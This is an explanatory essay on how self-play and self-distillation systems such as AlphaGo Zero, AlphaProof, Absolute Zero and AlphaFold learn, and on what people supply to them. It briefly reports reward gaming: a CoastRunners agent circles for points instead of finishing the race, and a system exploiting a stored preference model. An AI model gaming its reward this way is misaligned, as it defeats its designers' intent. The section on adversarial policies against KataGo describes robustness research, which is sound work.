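# Self-play and self-generated experience as a route to learning human preferences

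## How a system can learn from experience it generates itself

Most machine-learning systems learn from records that people made, such as captioned photographs, games between experts, and text from books and websites. Others learn mainly from experience they produce themselves. A program can play Go against itself millions of times, adjusting as it goes, and become stronger than any human player. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, reported that one such program, AlphaZero, started from random moves, given only the rules, and reached superhuman play at Go, chess and shogi.

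A program might be able to learn what people want in the same way, by practising on experience it generates itself, with only occasional human input. This is appealing because human data is expensive and finite. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), which applies the idea to language models, describes them as limited by the difficulty and number of the questions people write for them. Whether the method works for learning what people want depends mostly on how the program's practice is scored and on what "what people want" means.

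### The working vocabulary

A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which a system chooses its next action or answer. In chess, it takes the board position as input and outputs a probability for each legal move. *Reward* is the number that training tries to maximize, such as +1 for a won game and −1 for a lost one. In *reinforcement learning*, the system tries actions, receives reward, and shifts its policy towards actions that led to more reward, without being told which actions were correct.

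*Self-play* is training in which the other players are copies or earlier versions of the same system, as when a chess program plays both White and Black. In *self-distillation*, a model labels raw data, a filter keeps the labels that look most reliable, and the model trains on those mixed with true labels. A bird classifier, for instance, might predict the species in a million unlabelled photographs. Its developers might then train it on the highest-probability predictions and a few thousand photographs labelled by ornithologists. AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor, relied partly on this technique. A *verifier* is a rule or program that determines whether a result is a success. The proof checker Lean, for example, accepts valid mathematical proofs and rejects invalid ones.

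In game theory, a *zero-sum game* is one in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, as in chess. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows that an equilibrium can be worse for every player than another possible outcome. In the version given in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), two suspects each choose to confess or to lie. If both lie, each serves two years; if both confess, each serves seven; if only one confesses, the confessor serves one year and the liar eight. Confessing shortens a suspect's sentence by a year whatever the other does. The equilibrium is therefore for both to confess and serve seven years, even though each would serve only two if both lied.

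*KL divergence* measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average, weighted by the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of each action's probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second. If people at a junction turn left half the time and a policy turns left nine times in ten, the divergence of the policy from the people is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the two matched, it would be zero. Designers often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to discourage a policy from drifting away from some reference behaviour.

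### The loop, and what steers it

Under the differences of detail, these methods share a loop of four steps:

1. Generate: the current policy produces games, proofs, answers or labels.
2. Score: something assigns each result a number, or at least sorts good from bad.
3. Reinforce: training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely, or keeps the best results as new training data and discards the rest.
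4. Repeat, with the updated policy doing the generating.

More computing power lets a system do more of steps one, three and four, but step two sets the aim. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, a position paper on systems that improve without outside input, Schaul (2024) says that feedback "gives direction to learning" and that without it a system merely modifies itself.

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) retrained AlphaZero from scratch under nine altered sets of chess rules, with the same training settings each time. One variant changed only the scoring, so that stalemate, where a player has no legal move but is not in check, counted as a win for the side that forced it instead of a draw. After training, 37.2% of the decisive games ended in stalemate. Tomašev and colleagues call the figure inflated, because the program often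 stalemated its opponent when checkmate was also available. But this happened because the scoring rated the two endings equally, so training did not favour checkmate, the ending a chess player would expect.

In that case the designers were content with the behaviour their scoring produced, but this does not always happen. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes a program trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It circled endlessly, collecting points, and never finished the race. More practice would not have helped because, as Schaul observes, reinforcement learning uses feedback to correct behaviour but cannot correct the feedback itself.

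Schaul lists two conditions for the loop besides a sound scorer: coverage, meaning that the system keeps generating varied enough experience, and scale, meaning enough computing power and memory. Coverage is easy to overlook, but a scorer that ranks the best behaviour above every other may have no effect if the policy never produces that behaviour.

For human preferences, though, the hard part is scoring the system's attempts. Games come with a score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, points out that tasks such as ordering food, answering email or running a business do not, because their objective exists only in the intentions of the person who wants the job done. According to *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), most self-play work with language models concerns code and mathematics, where automatic verifiers supply the reward.

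Gabriel considers simulating a society in which good conduct could evolve. Many artificial agents would interact in a simulated social world, and the designers would select and refine the ones that appear most moral. This selection needs a criterion for "most moral", and Gabriel doubts whether anyone can rank agents that way. The simulation could generate any amount of experience, but the designers would still need a way to evaluate it.

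So the score has to come from somewhere else. The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton have proposed taking much of it from measurable signals in the world. The more common answer is to ask people. Schaul calls human preferences "aligned by definition", but argues that a system that keeps consulting people is no longer learning on its own, and that one using a stored model of their preferences can exploit that model. However, human preferences are aligned by definition only if the judgements people give are what the system should learn.

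### Three meanings of "human preferences"

"Human preferences" can mean the conventions people follow when they act together, the comparative judgements they give when asked, or the values they would endorse on reflection.

*Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 account of convention as arguably still the received view. On this account, a convention is a regular pattern of behaviour that solves a coordination problem, a situation in which people benefit from fitting their actions together and more than one way of doing so would work. For example, traffic flows equally well whether everyone drives on the left or everyone drives on the right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says conventions are "up to us", meaning that neither human nature nor the rest of the world dictates them, so one has to look at Britain to find out which side the British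 drive on.

Most current training methods collect comparative judgements. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on those methods, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed the results side by side. Unlike a question about who is president, the question of which poem is better has no answer key. A comparison records only which poem somebody picked. Lambert notes that the way a screen displays the options influences the choice, and that people's preferences can shift as they work through a long run of examples.

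Values endorsed on reflection are harder to pin down. Philosophers often describe this reflection as a search for reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts their principles and their judgements about cases to each other, in the light of argument, until they agree (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reflective Equilibrium*). This is unrelated to equilibrium in game theory. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) offers a time-dependent version, in which a person reflectively endorses a course of events to the degree that they still support it when looking back. They may come to reject a choice that pleased them at the time, or support one that hurt. This definition is hard to use in a training loop, because the loop needs a score during training and the person looks back only later.

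Evidence about any one of these is not by itself evidence about the others. Years of traffic footage would establish that British drivers keep left, but not that they value driving on the left. Gabriel gives three reasons to resist the more tempting inference from choices to values. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction. They have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. They also adapt to deprivation, so someone who has had few opportunities may come to want little. A model that predicted this person's choices perfectly would reproduce that resignation too.

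Inferring preferences from behaviour is also difficult because many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, and more data of the same kind may not distinguish between them. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a bias towards simpler explanations cannot rule out the hypothesis that people systematically choose what satisfies them least. Ruling it out requires an assumption about human rationality that the choices themselves do not supply. Tan and colleagues also argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them, often on the spot, out of reasons and values. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) similarly distinguishes what people really care about from their preferences, which depend on their current understanding of the options. On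 this view, one could in principle work out someone's preferences from their values, but inferring their values from their preferences is harder.

Comparisons still have some value. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) takes the position, which seems right, that preference judgements can be evidence about values but are not interchangeable with them. Anyone who uses them as evidence should explain why they are good evidence in the case at hand.

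For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found no definition or description of values in 79% of them, and found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values. The sample exaggerates the pattern somewhat, because Smart and colleagues drew it from papers that cite four influential works, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in the title. Classifying the papers also took judgement. Pairs of readers agreed about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, and about 86% of the time on whether it relied on preferences or principles. Even after generous allowance for these limitations, using preferences as a stand-in for values is common. Smart and colleagues quote one exception, from the OpenAI researchers who tuned the language model GPT-3 on human comparisons in 2022.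 These researchers wrote that their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, and did not claim to have captured human values more broadly.

### Where people come in

Occasional supervision here means a small amount of human input compared with the data a system generates for itself. People can provide this input at several points.

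| Human input | What people supply | Where it acts in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The legal moves and what counts as success | Generating and scoring |
| Labelled examples | Correct answers for some of the cases | The starting policy, and a check on self-made labels |
| Demonstrations | Recordings of people doing the task | The starting policy, or a reference that holds it in place |
| Comparisons | Verdicts on which of two results is better | Scoring |
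| Written principles | Standards that a model applies when it judges answers | Scoring |
| Pretraining text | The books, websites and conversations a language model first learns from | The starting policy, and scoring wherever a model acts as judge |

Leike and colleagues describe a division of labour that lets people give comparisons only occasionally. People teach a separate network, the reward model, what to aim for, and the system learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. The reward model scores the practice, so nobody has to comment on every attempt. Leike and colleagues state that the scheme assumes judging a result is easier than producing it for many tasks. This is plausible for a backflip or a restaurant booking, but less obviously true of advice whose consequences take years to appear.

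A small change can have a large effect. When the stalemate experiment changed one line of the rules of chess, more than a third of decisive games ended differently.

Pretraining text also complicates the definition. It can include more writing than anyone could read in a lifetime, and in much of it people explain what they like, regret and disapprove of. A language model that needs only a few thousand comparisons after pretraining has already had a great deal of human help, which a count of the comparisons alone leaves out. For example, *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* describes a method that needs no new training examples, but its algorithm requires a pretrained model and a reward function before the first round.

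## What people supplied to systems that taught themselves games, mathematics and code

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero is the standard example of a system that learned without human data. Its designers published a list of the human knowledge they had put into it, so readers can check how little there was.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. A group of stones with no empty point next to it is removed, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The developers of the first AlphaGo trained one network to predict human experts' moves and refined it through self-play, then trained a second network to predict who would win (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). A later version, built in much the same way, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero started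 from random weights and used no human games.

### The AlphaGo Zero loop

AlphaGo Zero's single neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each move and a number v that predicts the result for the player about to move. A v near +1 means a likely win, and a v near −1 means a likely loss. Both outputs are noise before training.

The program runs a Monte Carlo tree search before each move instead of playing straight from p. The search explores possible continuations of the game. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The bonus steers the search towards moves that the network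 rates highly or that the search has hardly examined. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages along the path that led there.

After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the search turns its visit counts into a new set of probabilities, π. Moves that looked good at first but led to trouble receive fewer visits, so π usually favours stronger moves than p does. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then supply the result z, which is +1 for every position where the eventual winner was to move and −1 for the others.

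Training adjusts the network to reduce

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network gave v = 0.2 and the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. For example, if the search gives two moves 80% and 20% and the network gave them 50% each, the term is −(0.8 × ln 0.5 + 0.2 × ln 0.5), or about 0.69. It would fall to its minimum of about 0.50 if the network also gave 80% and 20%. The last term helps to prevent overfitting by penalising large weights (θ stands for the weights, and c is 0.0001). The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which produce a better π to learn from.

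The rules enter this loop through z, and through the search whenever a simulation reaches the end of a game. Without them, the estimates from the network and the search would be based only on each other.

The program trained for about three days, playing 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the Seoul match.

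For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves in games from the KGS Go server. This network predicted human moves and the results of professional games better than AlphaGo Zero did, but it played worse, and AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. Self-play's weaker predictions are acceptable in a Go program, where the aim is to win, but they matter more in a system that is supposed to learn what people prefer, because predicting people is a large part of that task.

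### What the designers built in

The AlphaGo Zero paper lists four items of domain knowledge, which someone would have to replace before the program could learn a different game.

The designers of AlphaGo Zero gave it the rules of Go, including the legal moves in each position. The rules serve as a perfect simulator, because the search can use them to work out exactly what the board will look like after any sequence of moves. To determine the winner, the designers used Tromp–Taylor scoring, which a computer can apply to any final position. Chinese, Japanese and Korean scoring are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory. The designers also gave the network's input the shape of the board, a 19×19 grid, and made use of the symmetries of Go. A position is worth the same after a rotation or reflection, so every position could provide several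 training examples.

AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess and shogi, did not use the symmetries, because chess and shogi lack them, but it needed more elaborate encodings. Silver and colleagues represented a chess move as a choice among 4,672 possibilities, arranged by the square a piece leaves and the direction and distance it travels. They also added inputs for castling rights, repeated positions and moves without progress. Training with a plain list of moves instead was slightly slower but gave almost the same final result. They also added random noise to the search so that the program would try unusual moves, and they set the amount using the typical number of legal moves in each game. This noise helps provide the coverage that Schaul lists as a condition for self-improvement.

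In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the simulator used in search with a model of the game that their program, MuZero, learned from its own play. One part of the network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, a second predicts how those numbers change after a move and how much reward follows, and a third predicts good moves and the eventual result. The numbers only have to make these predictions accurate, and need not describe the board. The same algorithm matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a new record average score on 57 Atari video games.

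| Item | First AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | Expert moves | None | None | None |
| Rules used inside the search | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Learned |
| Results or rewards | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| Input | Hand-crafted features | Stones on a grid | Pieces on a grid, with counters for special rules | Board or screen |
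| Tree search | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |

MuZero learned to predict rewards from the true rewards that the game kept supplying, which were −1, 0 or +1 at the end of a board game and points in Atari. It learned how the game worked from experience, but its goal still came from outside.

Some programs in this family still learned from human games. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, first learned to imitate replays of human matches, then improved by playing in a league of versions of itself.

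### Were these programs blank slates?

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa", or as a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus rejected that description in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He treats what a mind can do as a function of its experience and its built-in algorithms, knowledge, and ways of representing information. A true blank slate would have no built-in knowledge or representations, and only a minimal algorithm for adjusting itself.

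AlphaGo Zero was given much more than this. Its programmers wrote the tree search, which the system did not learn through play. They also chose convolutional layers, a network design that recognises the same pattern of stones wherever it appears on the board. Special handling of symmetry was included for Go but not for chess, a choice that presumably took someone who knew both games. Marcus adds that most of the paper's seventeen authors knew Go well, and that one, Fan Hui, had been European champion.

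Marcus also compares AlphaGo Zero with an earlier DeepMind system for Atari games, which had no rules, no tree search and no game-specific encoding beyond the screen, the score and the joystick. He suspects that the Atari system would have failed at Go, and infers that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to the extra structure. He had no experiment to support this. MuZero, which came out the following year, is the nearest thing to one, and it supports him only in part. Its search worked without being given the rules. But it still used tree search, and when Schrittwieser and colleagues swapped its training method for one without search, it learned the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and finished with a much lower score.

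Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) makes the best-known case for the other side, though it does not mention Marcus. In Sutton's account, researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision first tried to build in what people knew about the task. This approach helped for a while and then stopped helping, and general methods that could use more computing power overtook it. Search and learning seem to him to be the two methods that scale without limit. He concludes that designers should build in only "meta-methods" that can discover the structure of the world, and should leave out their own ideas about space, objects, other agents or symmetries.

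Marcus and Sutton disagree less about AlphaZero than this suggests, because both list tree search, Marcus as innate machinery and Sutton as a general method. They do disagree about items such as symmetry, and here the evidence supports Sutton. AlphaZero ignored the symmetries of Go and still won 60 of 100 games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. It had also trained on 21 million games, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million, so extra computing may have made up for the missing knowledge, but Sutton recommends that substitution.

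Neither Marcus nor Sutton says much about the goal. Marcus's formula has no term for it. Sutton's examples are all tasks where people already agreed on what counted as success, such as winning at chess or transcribing speech correctly. A designer could accept all of *The Bitter Lesson* and still not know what to reward. Marcus does warn against generalising from Go, arguing that the same machinery may suit only two-player, zero-sum games without chance or hidden information. One of his counterexamples is Diplomacy, a board game in which players have to form coalitions.

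### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has no opponent, but the proof checker Lean is as strict as the rules of Go. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that treats proving as a one-player game. The position is the list of things still to prove. A move is a *tactic*, a short command that advances the proof by a step, and Lean either carries it out or rejects it. AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic, which favours short proofs. If a proof splits into several parts, only the longest part counts, which rewards dividing a problem evenly. As in AlphaZero, a network suggests moves and estimates how far there is to go, and a tree search looks ahead.

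People contributed far more than they did in Go. Before any reinforcement learning, the network trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people wrote for Mathlib, a public library of formal mathematics.

AlphaProof also needed problems, because mathematics has no single starting point like the empty Go board, from which self-play can reach all the other positions. Its developers collected about a million problems written in ordinary language and had a language model translate them into Lean, often in several versions, which gave about 80 million formal statements. Many translations may have been unfaithful, but this did little harm in training because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove any statement it was given.

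An unfaithful translation matters a great deal when somebody wants the answer to a particular question, because Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, not whether that statement is what the person meant. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, experts translated the five non-geometry problems by hand. AlphaProof proved three of them, including the competition's hardest problem, after two to three days of further training on variants of each one. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, it scored 28 points out of 42, in the silver-medal range.

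Lean also does not score what Hubert and colleagues call "mathematical taste, interestingness or beauty", and they describe how to give a system a sense of these as an open question. Mathematicians have strong preferences about which theorems are worth proving and which proofs are good, but apart from the reward for brevity, AlphaProof's 80,000 processor-days of practice were not aimed at those preferences.

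### Problems that a model sets itself

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed the human-written problems as well. A single language model invents programming exercises and then solves them, while a Python interpreter checks the work. Each exercise leaves out a program, its input or its output, so the model must write a program that fits some examples, find an input that leads to a given output, or predict what a program outputs. Python first checks that the proposed program finishes without an error, avoids a list of risky software packages and gives the same output twice, then uses that output to establish the right answer.

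The model earns a reward of 1 for solving an exercise. Its reward for setting one depends on how often it can solve it. If the model always succeeds or always fails, the reward is zero. Otherwise the reward is one minus the success rate, so an exercise the model solves in two attempts out of eight earns 0.75. This pushes the model towards exercises it can only just manage. Zhao and colleagues supplied one example to start the process, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they note that even this was optional.

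The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle is accurate only if pretraining does not count, and the results vary with the pretrained model. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 specialised in code improved from 23.9% to 39.1% on average across six mathematics benchmarks, although it had practised only on code. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 went from 3.4% to 6.8%. A rival method that used human-written problems raised Llama only to 7.2%, so the self-made exercises probably did not limit its improvement. More likely, practice mostly builds on what a model has already learned from its pretraining data, much of which people wrote.

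Zhao and colleagues also report that the Llama model occasionally produced worrying passages of reasoning during training, and they call for work on safety. The interpreter could not discourage these passages because it checked only the final answer against the correct one, and the rest of the reward depended on format.

### What an exact win condition leaves open

Even in a game, a system trained with a perfect scorer can have serious weaknesses. In theory, idealised forms of self-play in a two-player zero-sum game converge to an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested how close KataGo comes to this. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns through self-play in the style of AlphaZero.

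The attackers trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of the program and learned only from its own side of the games. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attackers could run that network on any position but could not see its weights, and the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. KataGo would pass while a few enemy stones remained inside its territory, the adversary would pass too, and the game would end. Human players normally agree that such stones are dead and remove them. Tromp–Taylor scoring, which KataGo had also trained under, leaves them on the board, so the territory did not count and KataGo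 lost.

Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. A new adversary, trained against the corrected program, exposed a more serious weakness by leading KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the last move. The table gives the new adversary's results as KataGo examines more positions per move. At 4,096 positions, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

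| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 positions | 97% |
| 1 million positions | 82% |
| 10 million positions | 72% |

This adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. An expert player on the team studied its games, then used its strategy without a computer's help and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training against the improved program, it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

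Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried harder to fix the weakness. They tested a KataGo network from May 2024, which had more than twice as much of this corrective training, and a new adversary still won 56% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. They also trained KataGo against a series of new adversaries over nine rounds of attack and defence. The final program could beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary won 42% of games at the same level of search. To test whether the weakness came from convolutional layers, they trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead, and an adversary beat it in 78% of games.

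The defences made attacks take more computing power, and some attacks worked only when the program's search was limited. But each program still lost to variants of a trick that a person can quickly learn to avoid. Tseng and colleagues largely rule out the network type as the cause and suspect self-play itself, though they do not exclude a more general weakness in deep learning. A program may never explore certain positions because it only plays an equally strong opponent with the same habits. The researchers suggest training against a more varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar did in its league.

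All of these games were scored correctly under the rules of Go. KataGo's self-play produced too few games that would have exposed the mistake, and correct scores for millions of other games did not make up for that.

### Why more practice kept helping

For the positions that practice does reach, these verifiers are fast, consistent and unaffected by persuasive wording in a way that human judges are not. Counting the points on a finished Go board takes almost no time compared with playing the game at 1,600 simulations per move, and the same final position always gets the same score. A proof that sounds authoritative but skips a step fails in Lean, whereas a tired human reader might let it through, and so might a reward model trained on that reader's verdicts.

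A judge's small errors matter more as a system practises more. If a judge wrongly approves one bad answer in a thousand, a system that produces a million bad answers during practice will receive reward for about a thousand of them, and training will make similar answers more common. When the rules of Go determine the reward, every game is scored correctly, so another million games give the system another million correct results to learn from.

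## What people supplied to protein-structure prediction

No program can check a predicted protein structure the way Lean checks a proof. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and its function depends on that shape. Biologists know the sequence of amino acids in billions of proteins, but predicting the shape from the sequence was an open problem for more than 50 years. Simulating the physics is impractical even for moderate-sized proteins, so checking a prediction takes a laboratory experiment.

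Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, described AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program that made accurate prediction routine. In 2020 they entered it in CASP14, the 14th round of a competition held every two years. Entrants predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet released. AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entrant.

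AlphaFold learned by comparing its predictions with structures that scientists had determined by experiment. It did not learn through self-play, although people often mention it alongside AlphaZero as a system that taught itself. Protein folding has no opponent or win condition. Jumper and colleagues report that training on the experimental structures alone was enough for high accuracy. They then used the program's own predictions to improve it further.

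### Fifty years of laboratory work

The experimental structures came from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a free public archive. According to *Electron microscopy holdings of the Protein Data Bank*, the archive opened in 1971 with seven structures, and nearly 60,000 structural biologists have contributed to it. It now holds more than 250,000 structures, according to *RCSB protein data Bank*. AlphaFold 2 trained on the structures released by the end of April 2018.

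Determining a single protein structure can take months or years. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) explain in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that scientists have to produce enough of the protein, purify it, find conditions in which they can prepare a sample, and collect good data. The work can fail at any of these steps. After decades of effort, experimental structures covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, while AlphaFold produced confident predictions for 58%.

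Several groups have estimated the cost of replacing the Protein Data Bank (PDB). When the archive held nearly 90,000 structures, *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* gave a range of $1 billion to $10 billion, citing a cost of about $70,000 per structure. Analysts at Rutgers University estimated $12 billion in 2017. RCSB PDB's *Impact*, a page from the archive's US data centre, now gives more than $20 billion, and another RCSB PDB page gives more than $23 billion. These figures are rough; the $20 billion, for instance, assumes a cost of $100,000 for each of 200,000 structures. Even by the lowest estimate, DeepMind could download, for free, labelled data that would cost $1 billion to replace.

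AlphaFold also depends on the sequences of related proteins, which it takes as input in an alignment. Positions that tend to change together during evolution give clues about the protein's shape. The team built one of the databases AlphaFold searches specifically for this purpose, and it covers 2.2 billion sequences. When Jumper and colleagues removed that database and a similar one, the average CASP14 score fell by 6.1 points out of 100.

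The designers also contributed knowledge of geometry. The distances between three points have to be consistent with one another, so they built a network that updates its estimates in triangles. This may have been less necessary than it seemed. *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the special components with general-purpose transformer blocks, the design behind most language models, and its largest model was competitive with the leading ones, as Sutton would have expected. However, that model trained on about nine million structures predicted by other programs, including AlphaFold 2, so it may have learned some of the geometry from them.

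Structural biologists supplied skill and labour, but a protein's shape does not depend on what they would like it to be. When people compare two poems, by contrast, their opinion is the measurement.

### How AlphaFold learned from its own predictions

Jumper and colleagues carried out self-distillation in four steps:

1. They trained a network on structures from the PDB.
2. They used it to predict structures for 355,993 varied sequences from Uniclust30, a public sequence database.
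3. They filtered the results to keep the predictions in which the network had high confidence.
4. They trained a new network of the same design from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from the predicted structures and 25% from the PDB.

Jumper and colleagues gave the second network less information than the first. The first network predicted structures from the full alignment of related sequences, while the second received only a sample of each alignment and a randomly chosen stretch of the protein. This made it difficult for the second network to learn to reproduce the first's predictions, mistakes included, as it could have done with identical inputs. Predicting the same structure from less evidence favours general rules about how proteins fold.

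To measure the effect of self-distillation, Jumper and colleagues trained a version of their model without it and compared that version with the average of three full versions. They tested both on 87 protein domains (sections that fold independently) from CASP14 and on 2,261 recent protein chains with little resemblance to known structures. They plot the loss of accuracy and describe the improvement from self-distillation as considerable.

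Wang, Lu and colleagues measured the results of a similar procedure in the SimpleFold experiments. They trained a medium-sized model on the PDB alone, used it to predict structures for unlabelled proteins, and trained a new model on both the PDB and the confident predictions. They then repeated the process, using the new model to make the predictions. The scores below compare distances between backbone atoms in the predicted and experimental structures, and a perfect prediction scores 1. CAMEO22 is a second set of test proteins.

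| Training data | CASP14 | CAMEO22 |
|---|---|---|
| PDB only | 0.644 | 0.799 |
| PDB and own predictions, first round | 0.694 | 0.813 |
| PDB and own predictions, second round | 0.696 | 0.819 |
| PDB and other programs' predictions | 0.714 | 0.850 |

Most of the gain came in the first round. In the second, the CASP14 score hardly changed, and a stricter score that counts all the atoms fell from 0.604 to 0.601. No new experimental results are added between rounds, whereas each new game of Go produces a new result under the rules. Self-distillation can help the model make better use of the PDB's data, and two rounds seem to have been enough to get most of that benefit here.

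Predictions from other programs helped SimpleFold more than its own did. Wang, Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because AlphaFold 2 uses alignments of related sequences, which SimpleFold does not. Training on AlphaFold 2's predictions can therefore give SimpleFold information that its own predictions lack.

Some developers have used AlphaFold's labels to skip the first step. *OpenProteinSet* describes OpenFold, a replication of AlphaFold 2. Training the initial network would have cost too much, so OpenFold's developers used AlphaFold 2 to label 270,000 proteins. On 90 domains from the next CASP competition, OpenFold scored 73.8 and AlphaFold 2 scored 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error.

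### Predicted structures in AlphaFold 3

In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) used predicted structures to fix a fault in their new model, which predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. The model starts with atoms in random positions and removes the randomness in steps, much as image generators do.

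Models like AlphaFold 3 tend to produce false details. Many proteins have stretches with no fixed shape, and AlphaFold 3 at first filled them with plausible-looking compact structure. Its developers therefore added predictions from an earlier program, AlphaFold-Multimer, to the training data. AlphaFold-Multimer predicts long, loose loops for these stretches, and AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same. Abramson and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the false structure but did not eliminate it.

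The method is called cross-distillation because the labels come from a different model. It worked because the older program did not have the new one's fault. People also had to notice the fault and find a program without it, a form of supervision that isn't included in a count of labelled examples.

### Why self-labelling can help

AlphaFold gives each amino acid in a prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well the atoms around it will match an experimental structure. Jumper and colleagues checked these scores against 10,795 protein chains that were newer than the training data. The best-fitting line was

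accuracy = 0.997 × confidence − 1.17

so a chain with a confidence of 90 had an expected accuracy of about 88.6. The correlation was 0.76, which leaves room for confident mistakes, but discarding low-confidence predictions will usually discard the worst ones. This calibration also depends on the PDB. The network learned to estimate its own accuracy from cases where an experiment had shown what its accuracy was.

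Most of these proteins also have one main structure, so each has a single correct answer. Suppose the first network predicts a certain kind of loop correctly in 90% of the proteins that contain it, and gets it wrong in a different way each time in the rest. The second network is then trained mostly on correct examples of the loop, plus some errors that have little in common. It will probably learn the correct version, and so make fewer mistakes than the first. If the first network had made the same mistake every time, the second would have learned that mistake.

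How much self-distillation helps depends on which predictions are kept for training. In *NeoaPred*, Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2024) used it to predict how short protein fragments sit in HLA molecules, which display the fragments on the cell surface for the immune system to inspect. The team had only 1,018 experimental structures and set aside a tenth of them for testing. Their initial model predicted structures for another 48,930 combinations of fragment and HLA molecule. They kept the 7,860 predictions (16%) with a confidence of at least 92 and trained the final model on these and the experimental structures.

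The final model was accurate, but adding the self-labelled data did not significantly reduce its error in evaluation, and Jiang and colleagues call the improvement modest. They had hoped the data would make up for a shortage of data on HLA-C, one group of HLA molecules. A strict filter may be part of the reason, because the predictions that pass it are mostly for cases the model already handles well, so the model learns little from them. A looser filter would let in more hard cases but also more errors.

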